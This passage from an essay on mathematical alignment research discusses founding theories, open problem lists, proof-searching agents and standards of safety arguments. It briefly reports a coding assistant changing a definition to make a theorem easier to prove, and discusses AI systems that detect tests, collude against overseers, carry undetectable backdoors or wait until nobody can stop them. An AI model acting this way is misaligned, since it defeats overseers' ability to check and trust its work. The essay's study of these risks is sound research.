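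Even Dewey wanted some of this research to continue, because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it and support could make an unusually large difference if it proved useful. He thought there should be enough research to find out whether it applied to advanced AI, and that MIRI, which then ran on about $2 million a year, was roughly the right size. Resolution's $160 million grant is 80 times that annual budget, so a sceptic who accepts Dewey's reasoning can support some formal work and still object to how fast it is growing.

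## Will alignment get a founding theory, as communication did?

Supporters of agent foundations answer critics such as Dewey with precedents from other subjects. *My research agenda in agent foundations* cites Newton's *Principia*, after which people could calculate how objects move, and the Church–Turing thesis, which sets out what computers can and cannot do. Shannon's theory of communication is the other usual example. All three subjects were once vague and became exact, so the study of agents might do the same.

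This argument treats three claims as one: that a founding theory exists, that people can find it in time, and that it would constrain the AI systems companies actually build. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Half a bit per use

In his 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon set aside what messages mean and asked how many different ones a receiver could tell apart. Suppose a line carries 0s and 1s and flips each one at random 11% of the time. The obvious remedy is to send every bit several times and take the majority. Three copies reduce the error rate to 3.4%, and five reduce it to 1.1%. Getting below one error in a million takes 25 copies, so near-perfect reliability by repetition would slow the line almost to a standstill.

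Shannon proved otherwise, and a rough count shows where the true limit lies.

1. If someone sends 1,000 bits, noise flips about 110 of them. There are roughly 2^500 ways to choose which 110.
2. Each message can therefore arrive as any of about 2^500 strings. The receiver can tell two messages apart only if their sets of strings hardly overlap.
3. There are 2^1000 possible strings, which leaves room for about 2^1000 / 2^500 = 2^500 messages. That is 500 bits of message for every 1,000 sent, or half a bit per use.

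For a line that flips each bit with probability p, the exact limit is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per use. Codes can make errors as rare as anyone wants only at rates below this limit. If the limit is 0.5 bits per use, an engineer can reject a claim to send 0.6 reliably without looking at the code. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to the limit until the 1990s, but they knew all that time how much they could still gain.

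### Looking for the equivalent in alignment

A comparable result for alignment would hold for every training method, including those nobody has invented yet. It might give the minimum amount of human feedback developers need before they can trust a system with a given level of ability at a given level of risk. Nobody has such a formula, and the candidates so far measure other quantities that may be related.

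Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes would serve an agent's goal as well as the outcome it brings about, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. But Levine's drone could score 10 bits whether it delivers a pizza or a bomb, so the score measures power. It also depends on which outcomes the researcher counts as possible.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Information Theory* page lists later attempts, among them John Wentworth's "Telephone Theorem", which uses Shannon's own mathematics. Wentworth argues that when information passes through a long chain of steps, anything the chain does not preserve exactly eventually disappears. In a gas, for example, the positions of individual molecules soon stop mattering to a distant observer, while the total energy still matters. If people and AI systems both have to describe the world using the information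 that survives, they may end up with similar concepts, which people could use to state what they want. The page also lists Condensation, the work on concepts that Gillen's team is continuing.

Other researchers start from learning. Kosoy would build the theory on regret. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call for a statistical theory of how structure in training data shapes structure in the trained model, because they think testing alone cannot provide assurance. Logical induction is perhaps the most complete success so far, but it is a theory of uncertainty about mathematics rather than of alignment.

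Shannon could measure the amount of information in a message without asking what the message was about. A theory of alignment that ignored meaning would leave out much of the problem, because researchers need to know whether a system's goal refers to what people care about, such as a patient's health, or to something that merely correlates with it, such as a good entry in the patient's record.

### Theories that came before and after the machines

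The famous precedents differ in whether the theory came early enough to guide the technology.

| Theory | Technology | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's mechanics, 1687 | Moon landing, 1969 | The theory, by 282 years |
| Carnot's limit on heat engines, 1824 | Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | The engine, by 112 years |
| Turing's account of computation, 1936 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer, 1945 | The theory, by 9 years |
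| Shannon's theory of communication, 1948 | Morse's telegraph line, 1844 | The telegraph, by 104 years |

Sadi Carnot's result resembles Shannon's. He showed that the upper limit on any heat engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. With a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 30°C, no design can turn more than 28% of the heat into work. But engineers had already been building steam engines for a century. Boilers also kept exploding long after physicists had completed the theory, and inspections and construction codes did much to make them safe.

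Kosoy draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. People built engines before thermodynamics and cannons before Newton, so deep learning may lack a theory only because the field is young. This is a fair argument that a theory exists, but it gives little reason to expect one before the machines are built.

Turing's work is a better precedent for theorists. *Agent foundations* points out that he wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and probably ran no experiments for his 1936 paper. He already knew a good deal about computing, and the essay credits agent foundations researchers with similar experience of agents. Newton, however, relied on Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which came from decades of observations. Many other laws of gravity are mathematically possible, and only observation could show which one holds. Theorists can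 work ahead of the technology if agency resembles computation, but if it resembles gravity, they need data from real agents, and language models are an obvious source.

Successful theories are also the ones people remember. In *Cybernetics*, published in 1948, the same year as Shannon's paper, Norbert Wiener promised a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Cybernetics studies goal-directed systems that correct themselves by feedback, a subject much closer to alignment than Shannon's. It influenced many fields but never produced a general theory as useful as his. W. Ross Ashby did contribute a general law, that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different ones. The law is true, but engineers cannot use it to calculate much about a mind. Today some supporters of active inference, which began in neuroscience, claim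 to have what Jan Kulveit, in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), calls a "super general theory of agency in living systems".

A list containing Newton, Turing and Shannon would look the same if 19 out of 20 attempts to found a theory had failed. Estimating the chance of success would also require a list of the failures, which nobody has compiled.

### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in 2018, is set in a world with aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, a mathematician, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, would point the nose at the Moon and let the pilot steer. Beth is trying to work out how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to launch a rocket from a cannon. Beth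 agrees, but thinks that anyone who knew how to aim a rocket would find the cannonball problem easy.

Newton's mechanics makes it easy to calculate the speed a cannonball needs to orbit the Earth. It is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometres a second. The cannonball stands for problems such as Löb's obstacle, which MIRI studied without expecting real AI systems to search for proofs in Peano arithmetic. Beth does not expect certainty from her theorems, but she wants to get past "an approximately 0% chance of success". MIRI likewise put alignment at the "what is calculus?" stage in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

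The dialogue illustrates Yudkowsky's view vividly but gives little evidence for it. Its argument depends largely on whether Alfonso's pilot can steer. Beth suspects that steering fins stop working at great heights, and readers know she is right because they know there is no air in space. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Developers may manage without a founding theory if they can keep correcting AI systems as those systems grow more capable, but if a sufficiently capable system resists correction, they need to have aligned it beforehand.

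*An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that mechanics was necessary for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. Engineers also needed stable fuels, heat-resistant materials and radios, some of which were at least as hard to develop as the theory. Manufacturers could not produce titanium in quantity until the 1930s. In 1800, someone determined to reach the Moon might have told chemists to stop trying to liquefy gases. That would have been a mistake, because rockets later used liquid oxygen. Similarly, alignment researchers who dismiss either theory or experiments may be discarding something they will need.

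### Like momentum or like fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there is a theory to find. His essay "Realism about rationality" compares momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought many people in agent foundations assumed intelligence was like momentum, whereas he expected it to be more like fitness.

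Kosoy replied that a field can be messy in its details and still have a simple general theory. Physics can limit the shapes that continents take, even though nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. She also pointed to cryptography. People had encrypted messages since ancient times with almost no theory, and a sceptic in the 1930s could have called the subject too messy to have one. Today the security of many protocols depends on a small number of well-studied mathematical conjectures.

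Ngo answered that the theory of evolution does not help anyone build a better bird. Biologists can conclude from it that species evolve faster when predators are around. The equivalent for AI might be that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, which is of little use for safety. Kosoy objected that a bird is an existing, badly designed system, whereas AI developers, like car makers, are building something new, and car makers rely on theory.

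Demski partly accepted the comparison with fitness but thought it did not weaken the case for his research. He argued that biologists who had noticed the similarities between animals but had no theory of evolution would have good reason to want one, even if it never predicted any particular animal exactly.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more concerned with whether anyone could build on such a theory. Programmers can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath because the circuits almost never fail. If each step of a 1,000-step calculation were right only 99% of the time, the whole calculation would be right about once in 23,000 tries. Shah thought that theories of rationality would always be too imprecise to support several further layers, and that real AI systems are at least two layers above them. *Something like realism about rationality* separates his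 doubt that a neat theory would help anyone align a real system from Ngo's doubt that one exists.

Filan replied that engineers can make a reliable layer out of unreliable parts, as Shannon's codes do with a line that flips 11% of its bits. Engineers can choose a suitable code because they know how noisy the line is, but nobody knows how far a trained network departs from a theory of ideal agents. Shah doubted that any limits on the difference would be tight enough to use.

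The participants had also been arguing about different things. Filan later observed that Shah took the sceptical view to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as political liberalism, while Demski took it to mean about as exact as population genetics. Issa Rice's 2020 summary, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, describes several possible "worlds" because it was unclear what the disagreement was about. HRAD, or "highly reliable agent designs", is MIRI's name for much of this research. Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the case for it into four arguments: that it has incidental benefits, clears up confusion, will let people specify AI systems precisely, and will help them predict what those systems do. A theory about as exact as population genetics could clear up a good deal of confusion, but a precise specification would need something closer to Shannon's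 theory.

Ngo now holds something close to the view he once criticised. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. His reversal is weak evidence that such a theory exists, because nobody had found one in the meantime.

### What would count as evidence

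In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing defined computation in very different ways, and Turing showed that the two definitions covered the same functions. This helped persuade logicians that they had found the right concept. Agent foundations would have similar support if researchers who started from different premises arrived at equivalent definitions of an agent or a goal. Appel and Kosoy's prediction market does not count, because logical induction partly inspired it. If researchers instead keep producing definitions that don't converge, or find nothing inside trained networks that behaves like a goal, Ngo's original doubt becomes more plausible.

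To answer Shah, theorists would need to make a surprising prediction about an existing model that experiments then confirm, or prove a limit that leads developers to abandon a design. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable are limits of this kind, though they concern models that someone built to deceive. The no coincidence principle would also bear on real networks if ARC could turn it into working estimates. Shah's view would gain support if a theory needed a new correction for every new model, or if developers made steady progress on alignment without theory.

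A commenter on *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors* was fairly optimistic that agent foundations would solve alignment. The commenter expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025 and set a deadline of 2030. 2025 has ended, and Gillen still describes his team's task as creating new theory. Kosoy told Petillo that a theory matters "practically in any world", because laws that delay dangerous AI only give people more time, and they must have something to do with that time.

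Theories have taken very different amounts of time to develop. Turing answered a question that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed eight years earlier. Shannon's paper came 24 years after Harry Nyquist's early work on the speed of telegraphs, and the *Principia* came 78 years after Kepler published his first laws. MIRI held its first research workshop 14 years ago, so agent foundations is not unusually slow by these standards, although this compares it only with theories that succeeded. If the shortest forecasts for dangerous AI are right, even another eight years would be too long.

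## Can relevant problems be stated so that a mathematician can solve them?

A mathematician could help with alignment before the field has a founding theory if someone supplied a suitable problem. In *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a forum discussion from 2022, a graduate student in mathematics asked for problems that were clear-cut, abstract and "solvable without reference to how the real world works". Someone replied that nobody yet knew how to state most open problems in AI safety precisely enough for mathematics to settle them.

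A problem suitable for a mathematician must be well defined, have some chance of being solved, and remain relevant to AI once it is stated formally. One commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion, thought many existing problems were either ill defined or too hard, and that formal versions could easily lose their relevance. A working mathematician in the same discussion felt the same way.

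### Three ways to fail

Counterfactuals about mathematical facts are an ill-defined problem. The agent that chose between $5 and $10 needed to know what would happen if it took the other bill. If its code determines its choice, that question is like asking what would be true if 7 were even. Then 14 would be divisible by 4, since it is twice 7. But 7 would still be 2 × 3 + 1, which is odd, and no rule determines which of these facts to keep. The commenter pointed out that a proper account of such "counterlogicals" needs philosophical progress first, because someone has to decide what properties they should have.

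General questions about arbitrary programs can be well defined and still be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever delete a certain file. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, deletes the file if the answer is "never", and otherwise stops without deleting it. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered. Mathematicians make progress by studying programs with more structure, but the commenter noted that agent foundations has involved proofs about programs from the beginning, including MIRI's work on successors.

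An attempt to define hidden messages in code shows how a problem can lose its relevance when it is formalized. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked people working on guaranteed safe AI for problems to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. Quinn Dougherty suggested certifying that a program carries no secret message. His draft definition compares two programs and requires them to have the same output, the same number of symbols and the same number of steps, among other things. A mathematician could prove that some pairs of programs meet these requirements. But a variable's name could contain the offer of a bribe, and Dougherty noted that the definition would not address this. He also had no example of a message, in the everyday sense, that could pass through the kind of hidden channel he defined.

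### Eight problems and a repository

Levine's survey, published in September 2026, is an attempt to meet all three demands. It has eight numbered problems: one in logic and game theory, one in probability, three in algebra, and three in analysis and geometry. A public repository called MAIS ("Math for AI Safety") has more background and groups a much longer collection of problems into eight research agendas. Anyone can submit solutions, corrections or new problems.

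AI models drafted the collection, and another model checked that each problem was unsolved, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. These checks don't measure difficulty, and an unsolved problem may be impossible. Levine addresses difficulty by giving most of the eight problems a small case to start on. One geometry problem concerns networks that add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by p. The task is to determine whether the simplest solutions, in the sense of singular learning theory, must use a mechanism that people can read from the weights. The starting case has p = 5 and nine neurons.

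Another problem is based on a known failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the researchers put the coin elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, puts the coin in a random place in a small fraction of the training episodes, and asks how likely a small network is to learn the wrong goal. Nobody knows the answer even for a network with two hidden neurons.

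Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which includes verdicts on submitted solutions alongside proofs checked in Lean. People still have to judge whether a formal statement means what they intended. In the Manifund grant proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a researcher says that no robust tools exist for judging this, and reports that the coding assistant Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The researcher recommends using software to compare a submitted solution with an agreed statement. This prevents such changes but does not show that the agreed statement was a good one.

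It helps if the problem statement is short. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) produced about 159,000 lines of Lean on programs that read each other's code. To know what they proved, a reader only has to trust an existing logic library and check ten definitions.

### A budget for cooperation

Nobody has worked out, for a standard proof system, how large k must be before two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k symbols cooperate. Levine's logic problem starts from the fact that, by Löb's theorem, P has a proof whenever □P → P does. Levine asks mathematicians to find, for a chosen proof system, the smallest general limit F(n, |P|) on the length of the shortest proof of P, where |P| is the length of P and □P → P has a proof of at most n symbols. With a polynomial limit and explicit constants, Löb's argument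 would give a maximum length for that proof as well as establishing that it exists.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a limit could give a value for k. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". The programs' code contains the number k, so any proof about them must include k's digits. Suppose the proof that the theorem starts from takes 1,000 symbols plus 10 for each digit of k, and the length of the proof of P is at most the square of that total.

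1. If k is 1,000,000, which has seven digits, the starting proof takes 1,070 symbols. The proof of P may then take up to 1,144,900 symbols, which is more than the programs will search.
2. If k is 2,000,000, the limit is still 1,144,900. Both programs are certain to find a proof, so they cooperate.

The real calculation needs Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. While auditing Levine's problem, an AI model found a gap in the theorem's published proof. Critch corrected the hypothesis in July 2026, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in Lean, though for a specially designed proof system.

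Related work shows that other researchers can take up a precisely stated problem, but also that such a problem can quickly become intractable. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about programs that read each other's code. One was to determine what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. DupocBot is essentially FairBot with a limit on its proof search. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for their proof system.

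1. "Cooperate" and "defect" play symmetrical roles in that system. Anyone who swaps the two words throughout a proof gets another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. Each program therefore finds the proof it wants exactly when the other does.
3. If both found proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only true statements.
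4. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A small change makes the problem much harder. CupodTrollBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, so it always cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. If it can, the proof system has a surprisingly short proof that it contains no short contradictions. Logicians don't know whether such proofs exist.

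A complete solution to Levine's problem would still be far from a deployed system. Trying every possible proof would take too long, since an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of length 100. The programs would need a quicker way to find the proof, or someone would have to give it to them. The programs would also need to prove something about a neural network's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models, and they hope interpretability research will identify features of a model that other agents could reason about.

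Real AI agents also rarely see each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. In one setting, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs had 47% of the information needed to identify an opponent. At 48%, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. The researchers treat this cooperation as a model of AI systems colluding against their overseers, so a developer might want to keep the systems' information about each other below such a threshold. A simulation of eight simple programs cannot establish where the threshold would be for language models.

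### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Levine's probability problem is closer to an experiment that a developer could run. It builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent's choices can reveal its model of the world if its goal is known.

Suppose an agent wants to cure patients and must choose between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. The experimenter makes the condition present with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and sees which treatment it picks. If the agent believes that A cures 90% of the patients it can help and B cures 60%, it is indifferent when 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), which gives α = 0.4. An experimenter who varies α and sees the agent switch treatments at 0.4 can infer that it considers A 1.5 times as effective as B. Further experiments can reveal the rest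 of the agent's model.

If the agent is slightly imperfect and may fall short of the best cure rate by up to 3 percentage points, it could switch anywhere between 0.38 and 0.42, and the inferred ratio could be anything from about 1.4 to 1.6. The theorem allows for such errors, but it assumes that the experimenter can learn the exact probability of each choice. A real agent makes only one choice per trial. Levine asks how many trials are enough to recover the model to a given accuracy, and suggests starting with two-variable diagrams.

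A solution would tell a developer how many tests to run, but only if the agent performs nearly as well as possible under every intervention in the experiment and its decision does not affect the circumstances that determine its score. The developer would also need to know the agent's goal, which is often what a safety researcher most wants to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's goals.

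### What earlier lists achieved

Earlier lists of open problems covered different kinds of work. From about 2012 to 2014, MIRI tried to divide alignment into small problems that mathematicians would enjoy. The list for ODYSSEY in 2025 was to cover several programmes, including heuristic arguments, singular learning theory and scalable oversight. ARC sent both technical and conceptual questions. Dougherty said he often struggled to list open problems in guaranteed safe AI, partly because much of what he thought about was basic engineering.

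In its call for work on complexity theory, UK AISI's Alignment Project asks for concepts as well as solutions. It compares the situation to information theory before entropy was defined, and suspects that defining some intuitive ideas in AI security mathematically could make intractable problems approachable. This is an accurate picture of the field, but it leaves applicants to find the definitions, which is the hardest part.

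The evidence that puzzles draw people in is anecdotal. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* asked whether MIRI's approach had ever won over someone whom the general arguments would have put off, or had produced obviously useful work. The 2022 discussion has some evidence that puzzles matter to mathematicians. The student could not work on a problem just because it was important, and another participant said that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had said much the same about himself. The student called one reply's suggestions, which included logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, "a lot of solid 'maybe's", which shows interest but does not show that a puzzle turned anyone into an alignment researcher.

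Solutions to such problems are easier to document than uses of them outside theory. Duclaux and colleagues answered several questions from the 2022 list and found that one of its examples was wrong. They then used the result about DupocBot and CupodBot in their own simulations, though this use is still theoretical.

### Who can pose the problem?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can point outsiders to the important parts of the problem, so he would expect little from any such list. He describes the missing work as using mathematics and introspection to investigate the core of how minds work. Someone who hasn't spent years on it would not have a problem statement to start from. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that he may be deluded about this.

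People can pose a useful problem without having the concept needed to solve it. Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given logical formula is valid, and Turing had to define "method" before he could show that none exists. Solvers can also improve a problem, as the correction to Critch's theorem shows. Some mathematicians prefer to create definitions, and one reply to the student said that people who enjoy turning messy questions into neat mathematics would find plenty to do in AI safety.

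Logical induction supports both sides of this question. It turned a vague topic into a precise criterion that other mathematicians can now study. But Garrabrant and colleagues were already working on MIRI's agenda, so the example does not show that outsiders could have found the criterion from a list of problems.

Another reply in the 2022 discussion predicted that the field would gradually need fewer theory builders and more problem solvers, and suggested that the student check back from time to time. Levine's eight problems are precise enough for a problem solver to start on one now. It is harder to check whether they matter for safety, because a correct solution would not answer that question.

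## Does a safety argument have to be a proof?

The solutions to most of Levine's problems would be theorems. A developer deciding whether an AI system is safe to release can also use weaker arguments, and researchers disagree about how weak an argument is acceptable. The table ranks four standards by how little room they leave for error in the reasoning itself.

| Standard | What supports the conclusion | Errors that can remain |
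|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program has checked every step | The formal statement differs from what people meant, or an assumption is false of the real system |
| Ordinary proof | Experts have read the argument | All of the above, plus gaps in the reasoning |
| Heuristic argument | An estimate that allows for all the structure people know about | All of the above, plus structure that nobody noticed or mentioned |
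| Experiment | The system's behaviour in a sample of cases | Failures that are too rare for the sample, or that occur only outside test conditions |

The ranking changes if arguments are ranked by how close they come to the system people will use. An experiment tests the real model, whereas most theorems in this field are about idealised agents. A developer can therefore learn more from a few thousand tests than from a flawless proof about a simplified agent. But a system that fails on average once in 3,300 conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 random ones without failing, and a system that detects a test may behave differently afterwards.

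Ordinary proofs are also less certain than they look. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, describes the proofs in research papers as blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. Some of these proofs can be followed by very few people. Proofs in alignment theory have already contained errors, in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem and in Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Still, even elaborate proofs can pass a complete check. According to *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), most mathematicians regard the successful computer verification of a construction called "liquid tensors" as support for the way they work.

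### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Levine's imaginary tool for inequalities returned a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. This can happen if someone reverses the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose she needs one constant C such that f(n) ≤ C·n for every positive whole number n, but mistakenly asks the tool to prove that for every n there is a C such that f(n) ≤ C·n. If f(n) = n², the second statement is true, because C can be n, but the first is false. The tool will quickly find a proof, and any proof checker will accept it.

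A safety specification can go wrong in the same way. "For every task, there is a time limit within which the system shuts down" allows a shutdown to take a minute for one task and a year for another. The operators wanted one time limit for all tasks.

Levine also mentions that such a tool can fail when a denominator is zero. In the proof assistant Lean, any number divided by zero is 0 by convention, so an uninspected system meets a specification that requires failures divided by inspections to be at most 1/1,000.

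A mathematician will probably notice that her lemma is too weak when the next step of her argument fails. She can then go back and correct the definition, as Levine recommends. Safety engineers may not discover a similar weakness in their argument until there is an accident.

A proof can also stop applying when the world changes. Suppose an engineer proves that a thermostat will always bring a cold room back to the right temperature, assuming that its output controls a heater. Levine imagines someone wiring it to an air conditioner instead. When the room cools, the thermostat raises its output, which makes the room even colder. The engineer's reasoning is still valid, but its assumption is now false. ARIA's certificates for physical systems depend on a world model in the same way.

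### What Lean has and has not added

Machine-checking is most useful where intuition is least reliable, as with programs that reason about each other's proofs. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues, who work on such programs in Lean, have an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow every step of the self-referential reasoning.

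Lean has made some alignment theory more trustworthy, but the reader still has to decide whether the definitions describe anything important. None of the theorems is about a trained network, and Lean has not yet made any deployed AI system safer.

The proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel apply to the code that actually runs. To do the same for a language model, engineers would need a precise statement of good behaviour and a proof that a model with billions of weights satisfies it.

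### Why mathematicians believe what they can't prove

Mathematicians are confident about many statements that nobody has proved, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all numbers are larger than that.

Gowers finds other evidence much more convincing. A random model of the primes predicts roughly how many ways there are to write each even number as a sum of two primes. For example, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many as other even numbers. The tables match these predictions closely. If the model were wrong, such precise predictions would probably have failed.

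He takes this pattern of reasoning from the mathematician George Pólya, and it also applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe system would always pass a particular test. If only 1% of dangerous systems would pass, a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to 99%. If 95% of dangerous systems would also pass, because they can tell they are being tested, a pass raises the probability only to 51%.

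Gowers thinks that when people call something "probably true", they are making a judgement about reasons. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π in the long run, though nobody can prove it. They have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding a bias, and nobody can imagine why one would begin later. According to the no-coincidence principle, which ARC also relies on, a large bias would need a reason.

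The same kind of confidence can be misplaced when a reason does exist. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places would naturally conclude that it was a whole number. Number theorists can explain why it comes so close to one. An AI system that behaved well in every test and badly after release would also break a long pattern, and researchers can easily imagine a reason, which is that it was waiting until nobody could stop it. They therefore have weaker grounds for trusting a long record of good behaviour than mathematicians have for trusting the digits of π.

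Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. Gowers gives the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the primes are distributed, at least a 90% chance of being true. Andrew Odlyzko, who did much of the computing that supports it, is agnostic. He examined cases around the 10^20th and thinks even those don't represent what happens much further out.

Gowers applies his no-coincidence principle only to "natural" statements, roughly those that mathematicians can state without arbitrary constants, but a statement about a trained network involves billions of particular numbers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* adapts the idea to circuits. The success of heuristics in number theory doesn't establish this version, so it needs its own evidence.

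### Where the random primes fail

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating each number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Soundararajan's *The distribution of prime numbers* explains where this model works and fails.

Near x = 10^100, a run of (ln x)^2.5 consecutive numbers starting at x is about 800,000 numbers long. Cramér's model predicts about 3,500 primes among them, give or take 59, or 1.7%. This percentage shrinks towards zero as x grows, so in the model every such run that starts far enough out contains almost exactly the predicted number of primes, in percentage terms. Mathematicians widely believed that the real primes behaved the same way.

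Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, however far out one goes, some runs of numbers contain more primes than expected by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer. Soundararajan sketches the proof by counting the primes in a grid.

1. Multiply together all the primes between (ln x)^0.9 and (ln x)/100, and call the product P. Each row of the grid is a run of (ln x)^2.5 consecutive numbers that begins just after a multiple of P, and successive rows begin at successive multiples. The numbers in any column therefore differ by multiples of P.
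2. If a column's position in the row shares a factor with P, every number in that column has the same factor, so the column contains no primes. The other columns contain roughly equal numbers of primes.
3. If divisibility by the different chosen primes were independent, 90% of the columns would remain, and the rows would contain the predicted number of primes on average.
4. It isn't quite independent. A position divisible by three of the chosen primes would have to be at least (ln x)^2.7, which is beyond the end of the row. With t = ln(10/9), the share of columns that remain is therefore 1 − t + t²/2, or about 90.02%.
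5. The grid contains about 0.02% more primes than the model predicts, so at least one row must have an excess of that size.

Step 2 assumes a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians can avoid this assumption by choosing P differently. In the version above, step 1 has no primes to choose from until x has more than 4 × 10^19 digits, so no table of primes could have shown this effect.

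Other mathematicians found similar irregularities in the numbers that are sums of two squares, and *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) finds that a model of Cramér's type also fails for patterns of primes. Gowers mentions "one or two subtle exceptions" to the random model, but he thinks mathematicians understand them well enough to remain confident in a suitably adjusted version.

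Maier's theorem fits the no-coincidence principle, because the excess has an explanation. It is still a warning to anyone who relies on a heuristic argument for safety. Mathematicians took 49 years to find the explanation, in a subject that many of them study, and until then the evidence gave them no reason to doubt the model.

### Choosing which reasons to show

Unlike a valid proof, which holds as long as its assumptions do, a heuristic estimate can change with every new consideration, so it matters who chooses the considerations.

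ARC illustrates its own kind of estimate with a sum of 20 terms, counting each unknown term as 4.5, the average of the digits 0 to 9. The first estimate is 90. If someone shows that two of the terms are 5 and 4, the new estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5, which is also 90.

Now suppose that the terms are two copies of each digit, so the true total is 90, and the person presenting the evidence wants a high estimate. She reveals only the ten largest digits, which add up to 70. The estimate becomes 70 + 10 × 4.5 = 115. Every digit she revealed is correct, but the estimate is too high because it treats the hidden digits as typical. Similarly, someone who wanted a high estimate of the number of twin primes could correct for divisibility by 2 without mentioning divisibility by 3.

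A company that wants to release a product has a similar motive, and so might an AI system that helps write its own safety case. One remedy is to let the person checking the estimate choose which digits to see. Another is to let an opponent reveal the rest, which is the idea behind debate, but neither method helps with a consideration that nobody has found.

### What each programme asks for

Researchers in verified AI set the highest standard, a machine-checkable proof. Complexity theorists want a theorem that holds against any opponent. ARC would accept an estimate that people can revise, but it also supports some work on proofs. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's support for work on compact proofs, which use an understanding of a network's parts to prove how well the network performs.

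Kosoy would settle for conjectures as well supported as those behind cryptography. That is a high standard, but it still relies on unproved statements. Much of internet security depends on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. According to Gowers, mathematicians are much less sure that factorising is hard than that P and NP are different. Some algorithms are already far faster than trying every possible factor, and in 2017 László Babai found an unexpectedly fast method for another problem that had seemed hard in a similar way.

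Agent foundations researchers often want definitions before they discuss standards of proof, because they don't yet know what conditions a safe successor would have to satisfy. Sceptics such as Dewey give more weight to methods that engineers can try on real systems.

Supporters of all five formal programmes doubt that good behaviour in tests is enough for a system that may later become more capable or face new situations. They also accept that a theorem about a bad model of the world gives little protection. They disagree mainly about which risk is worse. Those who favour proofs worry about a mistake hidden in a chain of plausible steps, while ARC worries that a proof about a large network would be too weak to be useful.

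### When an average is enough

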